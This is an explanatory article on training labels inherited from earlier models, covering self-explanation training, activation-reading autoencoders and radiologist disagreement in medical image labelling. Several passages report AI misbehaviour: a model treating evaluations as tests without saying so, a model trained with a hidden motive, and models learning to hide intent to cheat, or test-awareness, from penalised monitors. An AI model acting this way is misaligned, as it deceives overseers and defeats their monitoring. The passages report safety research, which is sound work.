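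In the feature task, the successor also improved on its training labels, which were descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public database of model features. To score a description, Li and colleagues had another model use it to predict where the feature would respond in new text, then computed the correlation with the real responses. The successor's descriptions scored 45.1 on a scale where 100 is perfect, and the original labels scored 43.3. Training on many noisy labels probably averaged out some of their random errors. However, the model that made the predictions had itself learned from Neuronpedia labels, so a fault shared by all those labels might not lower the score.

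Teaching a model to explain itself also takes little data. With 0.8% of the training data, the model reached 71% to 89% of its final performance on feature descriptions, depending on the measure. Li and colleagues warn that more faithful self-descriptions could encourage overseers to rely on them too heavily, and they want developers to check the descriptions with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

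### Labels from an earlier version of the model

In those experiments, the model under study stayed frozen while a copy learned to explain it. A developer who wants a product that can explain itself will deploy the copy, and training may have changed how the copy behaves. The labels it was trained on would then describe the model as it was before that training. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a model describes the earlier version or its current self.

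They trained Qwen3-8B to minimise a loss with two terms, one for explanations and one for behaviour:

Loss = E[−log p(e | q)] + λ × E[KL(p₀(y | x) ‖ p(y | x))]

E stands for an average over the training examples, p for the probabilities of the model being trained, and p₀ for those of the checkpoint. In the explanation term, q is a question about what would happen if someone removed the cue, and e is the answer recorded from the checkpoint. This term shrinks as the model gives e a higher probability. In the behaviour term, x is an ordinary question and y is its answer. KL divergence measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from the checkpoint's, and is zero when they are identical. The weight λ was 1 in the main experiments.

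Suppose the model gives the recorded explanation a probability of 0.5, for a loss of −ln 0.5 = 0.69. The checkpoint answered A with probability 0.9 and B with 0.1, and the model now gives them 0.6 and 0.4. That drift adds 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.23 to the loss, for a total of 0.92.

Guo and colleagues used three tasks, with a separate model for each:

- **Hints.** The model answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and the cue was a hint naming one of the options.
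- **Moral judgements.** The model judged whether the writers of 24,966 Reddit posts were at fault. The cue was an instruction that framed the story, which can affect how far a model flatters the user.
- **Refusals.** The model received harmless and harmful requests, and the cue was a description of the user, such as a teacher preparing sex-education materials. Another language model decided whether each reply was a refusal.

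After training, Guo and colleagues repeated the cue-removal experiments on the new model to obtain labels for its current behaviour. On the hint task, its explanations matched these new labels 88% of the time and the checkpoint's labels 78.5% of the time, although it had trained only on the checkpoint's labels. Where the two sets of labels disagreed, the explanations matched the model's current behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals. They call this introspective coupling.

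Without the behaviour term, the result reversed, and the explanations fitted the old checkpoint better than they fitted the model itself. The model's behaviour also drifted much further from the checkpoint's. During training on the hint task, the model's answers with and without the hint both matched the checkpoint's in about 86% of cases when the behaviour term was included, compared with 54% when it was left out.

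To test whether the new behaviour was simply easier to explain, the team trained a fresh copy of the checkpoint on the new model's behaviour and labels. The copy explained the new model correctly 78.5% of the time, well below the 88% the new model achieved when explaining itself. The team also looked for mechanisms shared by the answer and the explanation by moving activations between prompts and measuring how far each shifted. The two shifts had a correlation of 0.89 in the coupled model, 0.53 in the model trained without the behaviour term and 0.20 in the original checkpoint. The evidence was less clear for the answer the model would give without the hint, where the link appeared in only one direction.

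The hint result held in four other models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and it persisted through further training that changed behaviour. One run added warm, empathetic conversations, which earlier research had found to make models more sycophantic. The model's answers to the hinted questions changed, and its explanations changed with them, even though every explanation label still described the old checkpoint.

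### How much error the model inherits

In these experiments, the successor's explanations did not fit the checkpoint best, as they would have if it had simply copied its labels. This is probably because the model had another source of information. A network learning to outline a pneumothorax can learn which pixels to mark only from the mask, but a language model learning to predict its own answers can also use the process that produces them. When the labels agree with that process most of the time, using it is an efficient way to fit them, and it gives the current answer where the labels are out of date.

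This protection has limits. In one test, Guo and colleagues replaced a share of the labels with random wrong answers at every training step. Coupling appeared when at least 70% of the labels were correct, but explanations became poor when 60% or fewer were. In another test, they took all the labels from Llama-3.1-8B, whose correct explanations agreed with Qwen's in only 53% of cases. The trained Qwen model still described itself better than it described either original model, but its accuracy about itself fell from 88% to 69%, so it had evidently learned some of the errors in Llama's labels.

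The 70% threshold is also specific to its test setup. The test with random errors used a learning rate (the size of each training step) five times higher than the main experiments, because the wrong labels did little damage at the usual rate. Higher learning rates also widened the gap in favour of the model's current behaviour, even as that behaviour moved far from the checkpoint. This result conflicts with the idea that coupling depends on labels staying close to current behaviour, and Guo and colleagues do not resolve the conflict.

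Systematic gaps in the labels are more worrying than random errors. In the refusal task, hardly any training examples recorded a change from a helpful reply to a refusal, and the trained model never learned to report one. If a developer removed every example in which a model followed a bad hint, perhaps because they looked embarrassing, the next model could similarly learn to deny following hints.

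Even a fully accurate explanation does not change the behaviour it describes. If a model follows a wrong hint and correctly reports that it would have answered B without the hint, its answer is still wrong. The behaviour term makes this worse because it trains the new model to keep answering like the checkpoint, including where the checkpoint was sycophantic. The method can therefore correct an outdated explanation while training the new model to repeat a biased decision.

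Li and colleagues raise the possibility of training a model's behaviour to match its explanations, rather than the reverse. If a model follows hints but its explanations describe it as ignoring them, such training might teach it to ignore them. This could improve behaviour when the explanation describes a better way of deciding than the one the model used. If the explanation is persuasive but mistaken, the same training would teach the model the faulty reasoning it describes.

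### Translating internal activity into text

Another approach is to train a separate model to read activations and describe them in words. *LatentQA* pairs activations with automatically generated questions and answers, which serve as pseudo-labels, and trains a language model on them to answer questions about new activations. Activation oracles, which are models of this type, answer better after being trained to reconstruct text from activations. The training works only when researchers already know something about what the activations contain, for instance because they wrote the instructions the original model was processing. Using such a model to look for an unknown motive means trusting it well outside the cases it was trained on.

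Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for known answers by training two copies of a model together. The verbaliser turns an activation h into a text z, and the reconstructor sees only the text and tries to recover the activation. Training reduces the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

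Loss = E[‖h − R(z)‖²]

Here R(z) is the reconstructor's output. The team reports the share of variance explained, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect reconstruction. Their finished systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A good reconstruction does not guarantee a true description. Suppose an activation represents "some king of this dynasty". The verbaliser might always name one particular king, and the reconstructor might learn to turn that name back into the right activation. The description would then score highly despite being false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such errors in descriptions that often had the right theme but invented details, such as a specific king. Claims that recurred across neighbouring words were more likely to be true.

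The verbaliser also learned its writing format from another model. Training from scratch produced nonsense, so the team first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. Each summary described the text leading up to an activation, which is not necessarily what the activation contained. The summaries used short paragraphs under bold headings, and the verbaliser kept this format throughout later training. That training rewarded accurate reconstruction but also included a KL penalty, which helped keep the text readable and may have helped preserve the format. The format is harmless, but worse habits learned from the summaries could persist in the same way.

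Despite these faults, the readings can reveal things that written reasoning leaves out. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding. The readings showed signs that the model was treating the situation as a test 16% of the time, although its written output never mentioned this. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, the figure was 26%, compared with less than 1% in real conversations that users had agreed to share. These percentages cannot be checked independently, because nobody can observe directly whether a model has recognised a test. However, they fell when the researchers rewrote the tests to look more realistic, as one would expect if the readings were detecting that recognition.

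In another experiment, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden motive and had automated auditors try to find it. Auditors without access to the model's training data usually failed even with the readings, but they succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% with other tools.

In May 2026, Anthropic considered that the method required too much computation for large-scale monitoring during training, since it generates hundreds of tokens (pieces of text) for every activation. By December, according to Lindsey, Anthropic was using tools that translate activations into text as the basis of monitors for its deployed models. Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

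### Training on the readings

A developer who has readable descriptions of a model's activity may be tempted to train on them, for example by using them as labels for the next verbaliser. This would spread any invented details, as training on other faulty pseudo-labels does. Barez and colleagues warn of feedback loops in which automated explanations help to improve the models that later produce explanations. Scores could keep rising while the same errors became more entrenched.

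A developer could also use the readings to reward or penalise the model they describe. Suppose a company penalises its model whenever a reading mentions a test, and the share of programming problems with such readings falls from 26% to 2%. The model may have stopped treating the problems as tests, or it may still recognise them as tests but represent this in a form that the verbaliser doesn't pick up. The verbaliser reads activations from a single layer, so the information could survive in other layers. The readings would look the same in both cases, so the company could no longer use them to tell which had happened.

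Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that when training penalised written reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, a model could learn to hide the intention and keep cheating. The same outcome remains a prediction for readings of activations, but there is little reason to expect them to be safer. Training changes a network's activations directly, and it can lower the penalty this way without changing the behaviour.

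Developers can use the readings without making them a training target. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The readings suggested that the model was treating the user as a native speaker of that language, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a cause in the training data. They found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. The readings helped them decide where to look, and they could confirm the fault by examining the data itself.

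## How much radiologists disagree, and why the choice of reference matters

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could read the faulty training examples to confirm why Claude answered English questions in Russian. Developers can rarely check a label or mask for an X-ray this way. They usually ask radiologists whether it is right, and radiologists' answers vary a great deal even when no model has influenced them.

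### Single readers, majority votes and panels

*Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (Duggan, Reicher and colleagues, 2021) compared several ways of turning readers' opinions into a reference standard. The study used 1,100 chest X-rays from five Indian hospitals and looked at six findings. Nine radiologists worked in two separate groups, and a panel of three from each group read every image, so each image had six readers. The readers first worked alone. Each panel then discussed its disagreements online for up to two rounds, with the readers anonymous to one another, and a majority vote settled any remaining disagreements.

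The two groups had no contact, so the team could test each method by checking whether two panels using it reached the same answer. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works better when different readers see different images. Alpha is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when the readings are completely unreliable.

| Finding | Two single readers | Two majority votes | Two panels, positive if any reader says so | Two panels after discussion |
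|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airspace opacity | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Edema, moderate or worse | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

These values look worse than raw percentage agreement would. Even where alpha was about 0.3, the panels gave the same answer for more than 70% of the images, because most images were negative for any one finding. For example, if two panels each flag 100 of 1,000 images, but only 50 of those are the same images, they agree on 900 images, or 90%. Chance alone would produce 82% agreement, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44. Kappa reflects the disagreement better here, since each panel rejects half of the other's positive cases.

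The majority vote of three readers is a common reference standard. In 2018, *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis* used this standard on 420 images to compare a model with practising radiologists. Duggan and colleagues found that majority votes are more repeatable than single readings for every finding, but two such votes still agreed poorly on edema, nodules and pneumothorax. The exact levels of agreement would differ in an ordinary clinic, because Duggan's team deliberately included about 500 images with probable abnormalities.

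### Missed findings, different definitions and unclear images

Radiologists sometimes disagree because one of them overlooks something. In one example, individual readers missed a broken rib but quickly agreed it was there once a colleague pointed it out. In the first group, every disputed fracture was labeled "present" after discussion.

A majority vote works badly in such cases. Suppose each of three readers independently misses 30% of subtle fractures. At least two of them will miss the same fracture 21.6% of the time, and a majority will then call the rib intact. All three will miss it only 2.7% of the time, which is probably why two panels agreed best on fractures when a single positive reading was enough. That rule also produces more false alarms. If each reader wrongly flags 5% of healthy patients, at least one of the three will flag about 14% of them.

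Other disagreements concern definitions. Two readers may see the same heart and disagree about whether it is large enough to count as cardiomegaly. In one case, a reader who had lost the initial vote persuaded the rest of the panel by measuring the heart's width against the chest's. *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (2019) describes borderline cardiomegaly as a typical source of conflict. Radiologists who label images for a model tend to ignore borderline cases, while those who write reports may mention them with caveats to be safe.

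Readers can also agree that something is there but give it different names. In the first group, readers disagreed over whether 51 images showed airspace opacity or edema. After discussion, the panels called 20 of them opacity, 11 edema, 15 both and 5 neither. Opacity remains difficult in newer data. *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026) reports an average kappa of 0.48 between individual radiologists and the majority for airspace opacity, compared with 0.81 for hiatal hernia (part of the stomach pushing up into the chest). Both values probably overstate independent agreement, because the readers reviewed labels from a language model and each reader's vote counted towards the majority.

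Sometimes an X-ray doesn't show enough to make a diagnosis. Infection and fluid can look alike, and a faint line at the top of the lung may or may not be the edge of a pneumothorax. Duggan and colleagues show an image on which some readers in both groups saw a pneumothorax and others did not. After discussion, one panel called it positive and the other negative, and nobody can tell which was right without a CT scan.

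More readers can help catch missed findings, and written rules can reduce conflicts over definitions, but resolving an ambiguous image requires evidence from outside it. In practice, these causes of disagreement overlap. When one reader marks a small nodule and another does not, the second may have missed it, judged it too faint to count, or correctly recognized it as a blood vessel.

### Labels from images and labels from reports

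Most large collections of chest X-rays take their labels from the reports that radiologists wrote for patient care, which avoids the cost of new readings. Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, tested whether such labels can replace labels made from the images. Two consultant radiologists labelled 650 X-rays from Cambridge University Hospitals without seeing the reports or the patients' histories, and a senior radiologist settled their disagreements. The same consultants separately labelled the 650 reports without seeing the images.

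Of 794 findings labeled positive on the image, 469 (59%) were labeled negative in the report. Many of these may be omissions rather than contradictions, because a finding that the report did not mention counted as negative. Of 618 findings labeled positive in the report, 245 (40%) were labeled negative on the image.

The 59% is probably slightly too high. The counts in the paper's tables add up to 794 only if they include 121 images labelled "no finding", a label the reader gave to just 16 reports. Without that category, the reports would lack 52% to 54% of the abnormalities on the images, and the 40% would hardly change.

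Fytas and colleagues measured agreement with a version of kappa that allows three answers: negative, uncertain and positive. A disagreement between positive and negative counts four times as much as one that involves "uncertain".

| Finding | Two readers of the image | Two readers of the report | Final image label and first reader's report label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
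| Consolidation | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.22 |
| Lung opacity | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.56 |

The readers agreed well about what a report said and much less about what an image showed. The 0.94 for consolidation measures only how consistently two people interpreted the same text, and it would be just as high if the text were wrong. A developer who saw only that figure might think the label was nearly perfect.

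Much of the gap has a clinical explanation. Of the 165 cases where the final image label was positive for atelectasis, 123 (75%) had reports that did not list it as positive. Radiologists usually report what matters for the patient's immediate care and may leave out findings that are borderline or need no action, according to *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* (Kulkarni, Gawali and Kharat, 2021). Consolidation showed the opposite pattern, with 93 of 148 positive reports (63%) lacking a positive image label. The senior radiologist in Cambridge explained that doctors often use a patient's history to tell consolidation from other kinds of opacity. Someone reading the image without that history may choose the broader term.

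Two other papers also found disagreement between labels based on images and labels based on reports. *VisualCheXbert* (2021) compared radiologists' labels for the images in CheXpert's test set with radiologists' labels for the matching reports, and found an average kappa between 0.31 and 0.43, depending on how uncertain labels were counted. *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* covers 1,000 cases, and in 194 of them the report described an abnormality but reviewers of the image found none.

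Labels taken from the same report can differ depending on which section they come from. Fytas and colleagues also labelled 735 studies from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection from a Boston hospital, and they labelled two sections of each report separately. The findings section describes what the radiologist saw, and the impression gives the overall interpretation. For atelectasis, the kappa between the two sets of labels was only 0.20.

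Either source can be the right one, depending on the model's task. Image labels are better for a model that has to outline what is visible, and report labels are better for a model that should match a doctor's conclusion. A developer who mixes them may record an error when the model's output and the label differ only because they describe different things.

### A different reference can pick a different model

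The choice of reference also affects which model looks best. Fytas and colleagues used AUC to score 34 versions of existing models on the Cambridge images. GLoRIA and MRM, which had learned from paired X-rays and reports, were two of the leading models for atelectasis. The team had then trained both further on about 13,000 Cambridge images, using labels that a program extracted from reports.

| Reference for atelectasis | GLoRIA | MRM |
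|---|---|---|
| Final image labels | 0.73 (9th) | 0.77 (1st) |
| First reader's report labels | 0.77 (1st) | 0.74 (4th) |
| Second reader's report labels | 0.81 (1st) | 0.77 (4th) |

A developer choosing a source model to label more images would pick MRM using one reference and GLoRIA using the other. For consolidation, the model that ranked first against the image labels ranked 13th against the report labels.

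The ranks make these swaps look more certain than they are. The 95% confidence intervals for GLoRIA and MRM overlapped on both the image labels and the report labels. On the image labels, they were 0.69 to 0.77 for GLoRIA and 0.73 to 0.80 for MRM. The first report reader marked only 58 cases of atelectasis, so a few patients could change the order.

The pattern across all the models is better evidence, and Fytas and colleagues measured it with rank correlations, which are 1 when two references produce the same order of models and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. For pleural effusion, the correlation between image and report rankings was about 0.96. For atelectasis, it was 0.80 to 0.87 across all models, but only about 0.21 among the ten models trained on paired images and text and then trained further on Cambridge data. Any of these references can separate a good model from a useless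 one, but they are much less reliable for choosing among the best few, which is the choice a developer usually faces.

MRM came first with every reference when results were averaged over the four findings, so a developer who looked only at the average would miss the conflict between references.

### Errors in public labels

In public datasets, a program usually extracts the labels from the reports, which adds another source of error. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, asked two radiologists to check 120 images from MIMIC-CXR and 120 from CheXpert. The radiologists agreed with 52% and 59% of the MIMIC-CXR labels, and with 49% and 50% of the CheXpert labels.

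Most of these conflicts seem to be extraction errors. In CheXpert, at least one radiologist rejected the label for 70 images, and the original report supported the radiologist in 64 of those cases. The proportion in MIMIC-CXR was similar. In one case, the program labelled an image as pneumonia although the report concluded that there was "no definite focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia", and both radiologists who checked the image agreed with the report.

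Some of the conflict arose because the two radiologists disagreed with each other on about 20% of the images in each dataset. Usually one accepted the label and the other saw nothing abnormal or could not make out the finding. Rafferty and Rajan also caused some of the conflict by treating the datasets' label "lung lesion" as lung cancer. A lesion is not always cancer, and this category had some of the lowest agreement, at 15% to 40%.

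The sample was small, with 20 images for each of six categories. One radiologist accepted 6 of the 20 pneumothorax labels in MIMIC-CXR (30%, with a 95% interval of roughly 12% to 54%). Because each category had the same number of images, the totals cannot be used to estimate the error rate of a whole dataset. The radiologists also saw each label before judging it, which may have made them more likely to accept it.

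*When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth* (Agudelo-Londoño, Pino-Román and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger gap for cardiomegaly. The researchers compared MIMIC-CXR's labels with radiologists' readings of 2,160 studies. The radiologists confirmed cardiomegaly in 1,080 studies, but the dataset's labels marked it in only 14 of those, or 1.3%.

This time, most of the misses came from the reports rather than the program that read them. Only 55 of the 1,066 missed cases had a report that explicitly denied cardiomegaly. The other reports did not mention that the heart was enlarged, so the dataset had no positive label for those cases, and a better program could not have recovered one. Of those cases, 979 were labeled "no finding".

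The 1.3% error rate may not apply to all of MIMIC-CXR. The study excluded bedside X-rays and patients who went to intensive care, and it matched patients with and without cardiomegaly on age and several other features. More than 90% of the sample had the label "no finding". The radiologists could also see the original reports and any side views, not just the frontal image.

Other results from the same dataset conflict with one another. The radiologists working with Rafferty and Rajan accepted 80% and 95% of the cardiomegaly labels they checked. In the 735 MIMIC-CXR studies that Fytas and colleagues labelled, the findings sections were positive for cardiomegaly in 188 cases, but the two image readers marked only 27 and 9. Agudelo-Londoño and colleagues found the opposite, with image readers marking more enlarged hearts than were recorded in the reports. Different limits for an enlarged heart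 could explain much of this conflict, and the studies also covered different patients.

### What adjudication can and cannot repair

Members of a panel tend to reach agreement when they discuss cases. Kulkarni and colleagues cite a chest X-ray study in which full consensus among radiologists rose from 41.8% after the first readings to 96.8% after adjudication. In the experiment by Duggan and colleagues, panels settled 88% of their disagreements within two rounds.

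Agreement between separate panels is a harder test, and discussion improved it for only some findings. Compared with a majority vote, discussion raised alpha from 0.64 to 0.74 for fractures and from 0.30 to 0.44 for edema. It made no difference for pneumothorax and slightly lowered agreement on nodules. One group had become more likely to give uncertain answers about nodules, and the analysis counted those answers as positive.

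After discussion, the second group also continued to report more abnormalities than the first for every finding except fractures, with between 25 and 66 more positive images per finding. Each panel could reach a consensus while the groups kept different standards. Adjudication can correct a mistake that a colleague notices, but if everyone on a panel applies the same low threshold, nobody has a reason to object.

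The Cambridge labels show how adjudication can turn one reader's standard into the reference. For cardiomegaly, the first reader marked 153 images as positive and the second marked 21. After the senior radiologist settled their disagreements, the final count was 21. For atelectasis, the first reader marked 44, the second marked 165, and the final count was 165. The final counts of negative and uncertain images also matched the second reader's for both findings.

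Matching totals do not prove that every label was the same. For atelectasis, however, Fytas and colleagues trained a small network that perfectly predicted the final labels from the two readers' answers. The simplest explanation is that the senior radiologist sided with the second reader every time. That may have been right, but the final labels would then reflect the second reader's definition rather than a compromise between the two.

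A fixed rule for combining readers' labels can go wrong for the same reason. One such rule marks a finding as positive whenever either reader did. For atelectasis, it came close to the senior radiologist's labels, with a kappa of about 0.90. For cardiomegaly, it would mark at least 153 images as positive instead of 21. Fytas and colleagues used this rule for MIMIC-CXR, where no senior radiologist had settled the disagreements. They had checked it mainly on four findings, which did not include cardiomegaly.

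A panel can also agree and be wrong because the X-ray does not show the disease. If three radiologists cannot see a small pneumothorax, discussing the same image further will not reveal it. In the dental studies that Alkhattab and Bokhary compared, a model's measured sensitivity was much lower when the reference came from three-dimensional scans. Duggan and colleagues had no CT scans to check their panels against, so their results show which methods are repeatable but not which are accurate.

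### One convention learned as fact

These differences are lost when a developer stores only one answer per image. If a successor model reproduced the second Cambridge reader's cardiomegaly labels exactly, its sensitivity would be 1.0 against that reader but at most 21/153 = 0.14 against the first. The two tests would differ only in the definition of an enlarged heart, and the stored labels would not show the successor that a second definition existed.

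A mask hides even more disagreement, because it must also fix a border. If two of three readers see a thin pneumothorax, the majority's mask has the same sharp outline as if all three had been sure. If only one reader sees it, the mask is empty, and the model is trained as if the lung were certainly normal. The successor learns the readers' rule about where disease begins along with the anatomy. If it later produces pseudo-labels, it will apply that rule to images no radiologist has read.

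Developers can keep some of this information by recording each reader's answer or by training on probabilities, such as 0.67 when two of three readers see a finding. Rafferty and Rajan favour keeping uncertain labels but note that researchers have not agreed on how to use them. Tests often exclude these labels. Fytas and colleagues followed this standard practice when they scored the models, although their final image labels included about 250 uncertain ones, so the scores do not cover the cases that the experts could not decide.

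## What happens when experts correct a model's draft

Experts who edit the same model's draft start from the same mask, so much of their disagreement disappears. This is partly because the draft helps them avoid careless mistakes. But they may also fail to correct the same errors in the draft, in which case their agreement is not evidence that the mask is right.

### From draft to training label

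Experts first label a small batch of images by hand, and developers train a model on it. The model drafts masks for new images, the experts edit the drafts, and the developers retrain the model on the edited masks. *On the construction of a large-scale database* (Jabbarpour, Moulton and colleagues, 2025) describes such a loop for lung scans that doctors use to look for blood clots. Annotators outlined areas of poor blood flow by hand to train the model, and for later scans they approve or correct the areas it proposes. The team hopes the model will eventually work alone.

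An expert drawing a mask from scratch has to decide where the disease is, while an expert editing a draft only has to decide whether anything looks wrong enough to change. This makes anchoring more likely, meaning that the starting point pulls the final judgement towards it. For example, a border that is slightly too tight still looks reasonable, so the expert may leave it alone.

Omissions are even easier to overlook because, unlike false marks, they don't draw the reader's eye to the spot. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) distinguishes omission errors, in which a person overlooks something the model missed, from commission errors, in which a person accepts a false suggestion.

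Partial corrections also raise the model's score. Suppose a sinus covers 100 pixels, and the draft marks 80 of them and nothing else. The draft's true Dice score is 160/180 = 0.89. If an expert adds 10 of the 20 missing pixels, the draft scores 160/170 = 0.94 against the edited mask. If the expert accepts the draft unchanged, it scores 1.00.

### The skull-base study

*Clinician-Guided Deep Learning Segmentation of Skull Base Pneumatization on Computed Tomography* (Ionescu, Ráduly and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on CT scans of two air-filled spaces: the mastoid, a honeycomb of small air cells in the bone behind the ear, and the sphenoid sinus, a larger cavity in the centre of the skull base. For each space, the team drew 15 masks by hand and trained a model on them. They then corrected the model's draft masks in batches of 10 to 20, retraining it after each batch. They reserved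 28 mastoids from 14 patients and 17 sphenoid sinuses for testing.

Two experts each corrected the finished models' masks for the reserved scans, and the team compared the original masks with the corrected ones. The corrected masks are an AI-assisted reference, because the experts saw the models' output. While revising the paper, the team added a blind reference, for which the two experts traced eight of the mastoids and ten of the sphenoid sinuses without seeing the models' masks or each other's.

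| Mean Dice score | Mastoid | Sphenoid sinus |
|---|---|---|
| Model against each expert's corrected masks | 0.97 and 0.95 | 0.94 and 0.93 |
| One expert's corrected masks against the other's | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Model against each expert's blind masks | 0.81 and 0.81 | 0.85 and 0.83 |
| One expert's blind masks against the other's | 0.80 | 0.91 |

For the mastoid, the model's score fell steeply against the blind masks. But the two experts agreed with each other at only 0.80 when they worked blind, and the model agreed with each of them just as closely. The drop therefore does not show that the model was poor.

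On the sphenoid, blind experts agreed with each other at 0.91, while the model reached only 0.83 to 0.85, and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. But the model scored above 0.91 against the corrected masks. A developer who had only those AI-assisted masks might have concluded that the model was at least as good as a second expert.

The model's sphenoid masks were too small, mainly in the recesses at the back, bottom and sides. One expert's blind masks were larger by an average of 2.0 mL, and the other's by 2.6 mL. The average sinus in the training labels was 9.4 mL, so if these ten were of typical size, the model left out roughly a fifth to a quarter of each. The model's masks were a median of 11% smaller than the first expert's corrected masks for all 17 sinuses. This rough comparison suggests that the expert restored only part of what was missing.

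Most of the errors were also close to the true border. The team measured how much of the model's border matched the border an expert drew blind. For the sphenoid, the match was 0.71 to 0.76 with a tolerance of 1 mm and about 0.90 with 2 mm. The drafts therefore looked anatomically plausible, which makes such errors easy to leave in place.

Ionescu and colleagues warn that the assisted and blind scores are not directly comparable, because they cover different numbers of scans. They do not give separate assisted scores for the scans that the experts also traced blind, but the overall average sets a lower limit on the average for those scans. The 17 sphenoid scores against the first expert's corrected masks averaged 0.9426, for a total of 16.02. Even if the seven sinuses without blind masks all scored a perfect 1, the other ten must total at least 9.02, an average of 0.90. Those ten averaged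 0.85 against the same expert's blind masks.

The same calculation gives at least 0.89 for the second expert's corrected sphenoid masks, compared with 0.83 for the blind ones. For the mastoid, the minimum is 0.89 for one expert and 0.84 for the other, compared with 0.81 for both experts' blind masks. The choice of scans therefore cannot explain the whole gap.

Eight mastoids and ten sinuses are very small samples, and all the scans came from one hospital. The team also picked the scans by hand, but before looking at the model's performance on each one. The experts were a neurosurgery resident, who was the paper's first author, and a senior ear, nose and throat specialist, and other experts might have edited more or less than they did.

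### The same readers with and without drafts

A stronger design has the same people label the same cases twice, once by hand and once from a model's drafts. In *Improving assessment of lesions in longitudinal CT scans* (Hering, Westphal and colleagues, 2024), three radiologists did this when outlining 261 melanoma metastases on follow-up CT scans. The two sessions for each scan were about two weeks apart. Another radiologist had drawn the reference masks by hand, in consensus with two senior colleagues.

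| Median Dice score | By hand | From drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Between pairs of readers | 0.80 to 0.82 | 0.85 to 1.0 |
| Between each reader and the reference | 0.81 to 0.82 | 0.80 to 0.84 |

When the readers worked from drafts, they agreed much more with one another but hardly any more with the reference. Two of the three accepted more than half of the drafts unchanged, so the median agreement between them was a perfect 1.0.

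The draft also influenced the finished mask more than the reader did. The first reader's assisted masks had a median Dice score of 0.83 against that reader's own hand-drawn masks, but 1.0 against the second reader's assisted masks. The other two readers' assisted masks were also closer to a colleague's assisted masks than to their own hand-drawn ones.

These results do not show that drafts made the masks worse. However, the radiologist who drew the reference had also drawn masks used to train the model. Hering and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have learned that radiologist's style, which would favour the assisted masks.

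Agreement rose even more in an ophthalmology study. In *Retinal lesion annotation on fundus imaging*, Lepetit-Aimon, Playout and colleagues (2026) asked three senior retina specialists to mark four kinds of diabetic damage by hand on 51 photographs of the retina. Their mean IoU was 0.16. Three annotators then corrected a model's drafts for 16 of the same photographs, and their IoU was 0.71.

About 90% of the lesions in the corrected masks came straight from the drafts. The annotators kept 448 drafted lesions, counting a lesion once for each annotator who kept it, and changed the outlines of only four. Even the lesions they added by hand were about the same size as the model's. Lepetit-Aimon and colleagues suggest that the drafts acted as unwritten instructions about how finely to draw.

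Only one specialist took part in both phases, and the other two annotators in the second phase were junior. The team accepts that the change in annotators may explain part of the improvement, but that change can't explain why almost all the retained outlines were identical.

The most striking change was for microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels of the retina. When the specialists worked by hand, all three found the same microaneurysm only 10% of the time. Their agreement on detection, measured by F1, was 0.37 by hand and 0.99 with the model's drafts. They raised almost no objections to the model's selection, but the study had no independent reference to show how many of the marked lesions were real.

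### Which errors survive

Annotators do remove errors they can easily see. The retinal model was bad at finding cotton-wool spots (pale, fluffy patches on the retina), and annotators deleted 13 of the 14 it had drawn. One specialist also added 20 haemorrhages, about as many as the model had found. But the annotators rarely made the same correction. No two annotators added the same lesion, and of the 37 lesions they deleted, only 9 were deleted by more than one person.

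People who edit a model's draft heavily may still be anchored to it. In the video-labelling experiment in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), annotators accepted only 24% of the model's segments unchanged, but they deleted none. They moved boundaries, changed labels, and split or merged segments, so the model's original segmentation may still have shaped their work.

The best evidence about omissions comes from *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues, 2025). Seven radiologists examined 336 X-rays of children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a genetic disease that makes bones fragile, then examined them again at least eight weeks later with a commercial AI tool. Like experts who correct a model's training labels, they had to choose between their own judgement and the model's,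 although their task was diagnosis.

Agreement between the seven radiologists rose from a kappa of 0.52 per examination without the AI to 0.74 with it. But the AI was usually wrong when most of them disagreed with it. In the unaided round, at least five of the seven reached a different conclusion from the AI in 86 cases, and they were right in 76. The AI had missed a fracture in 52 of those 76 cases.

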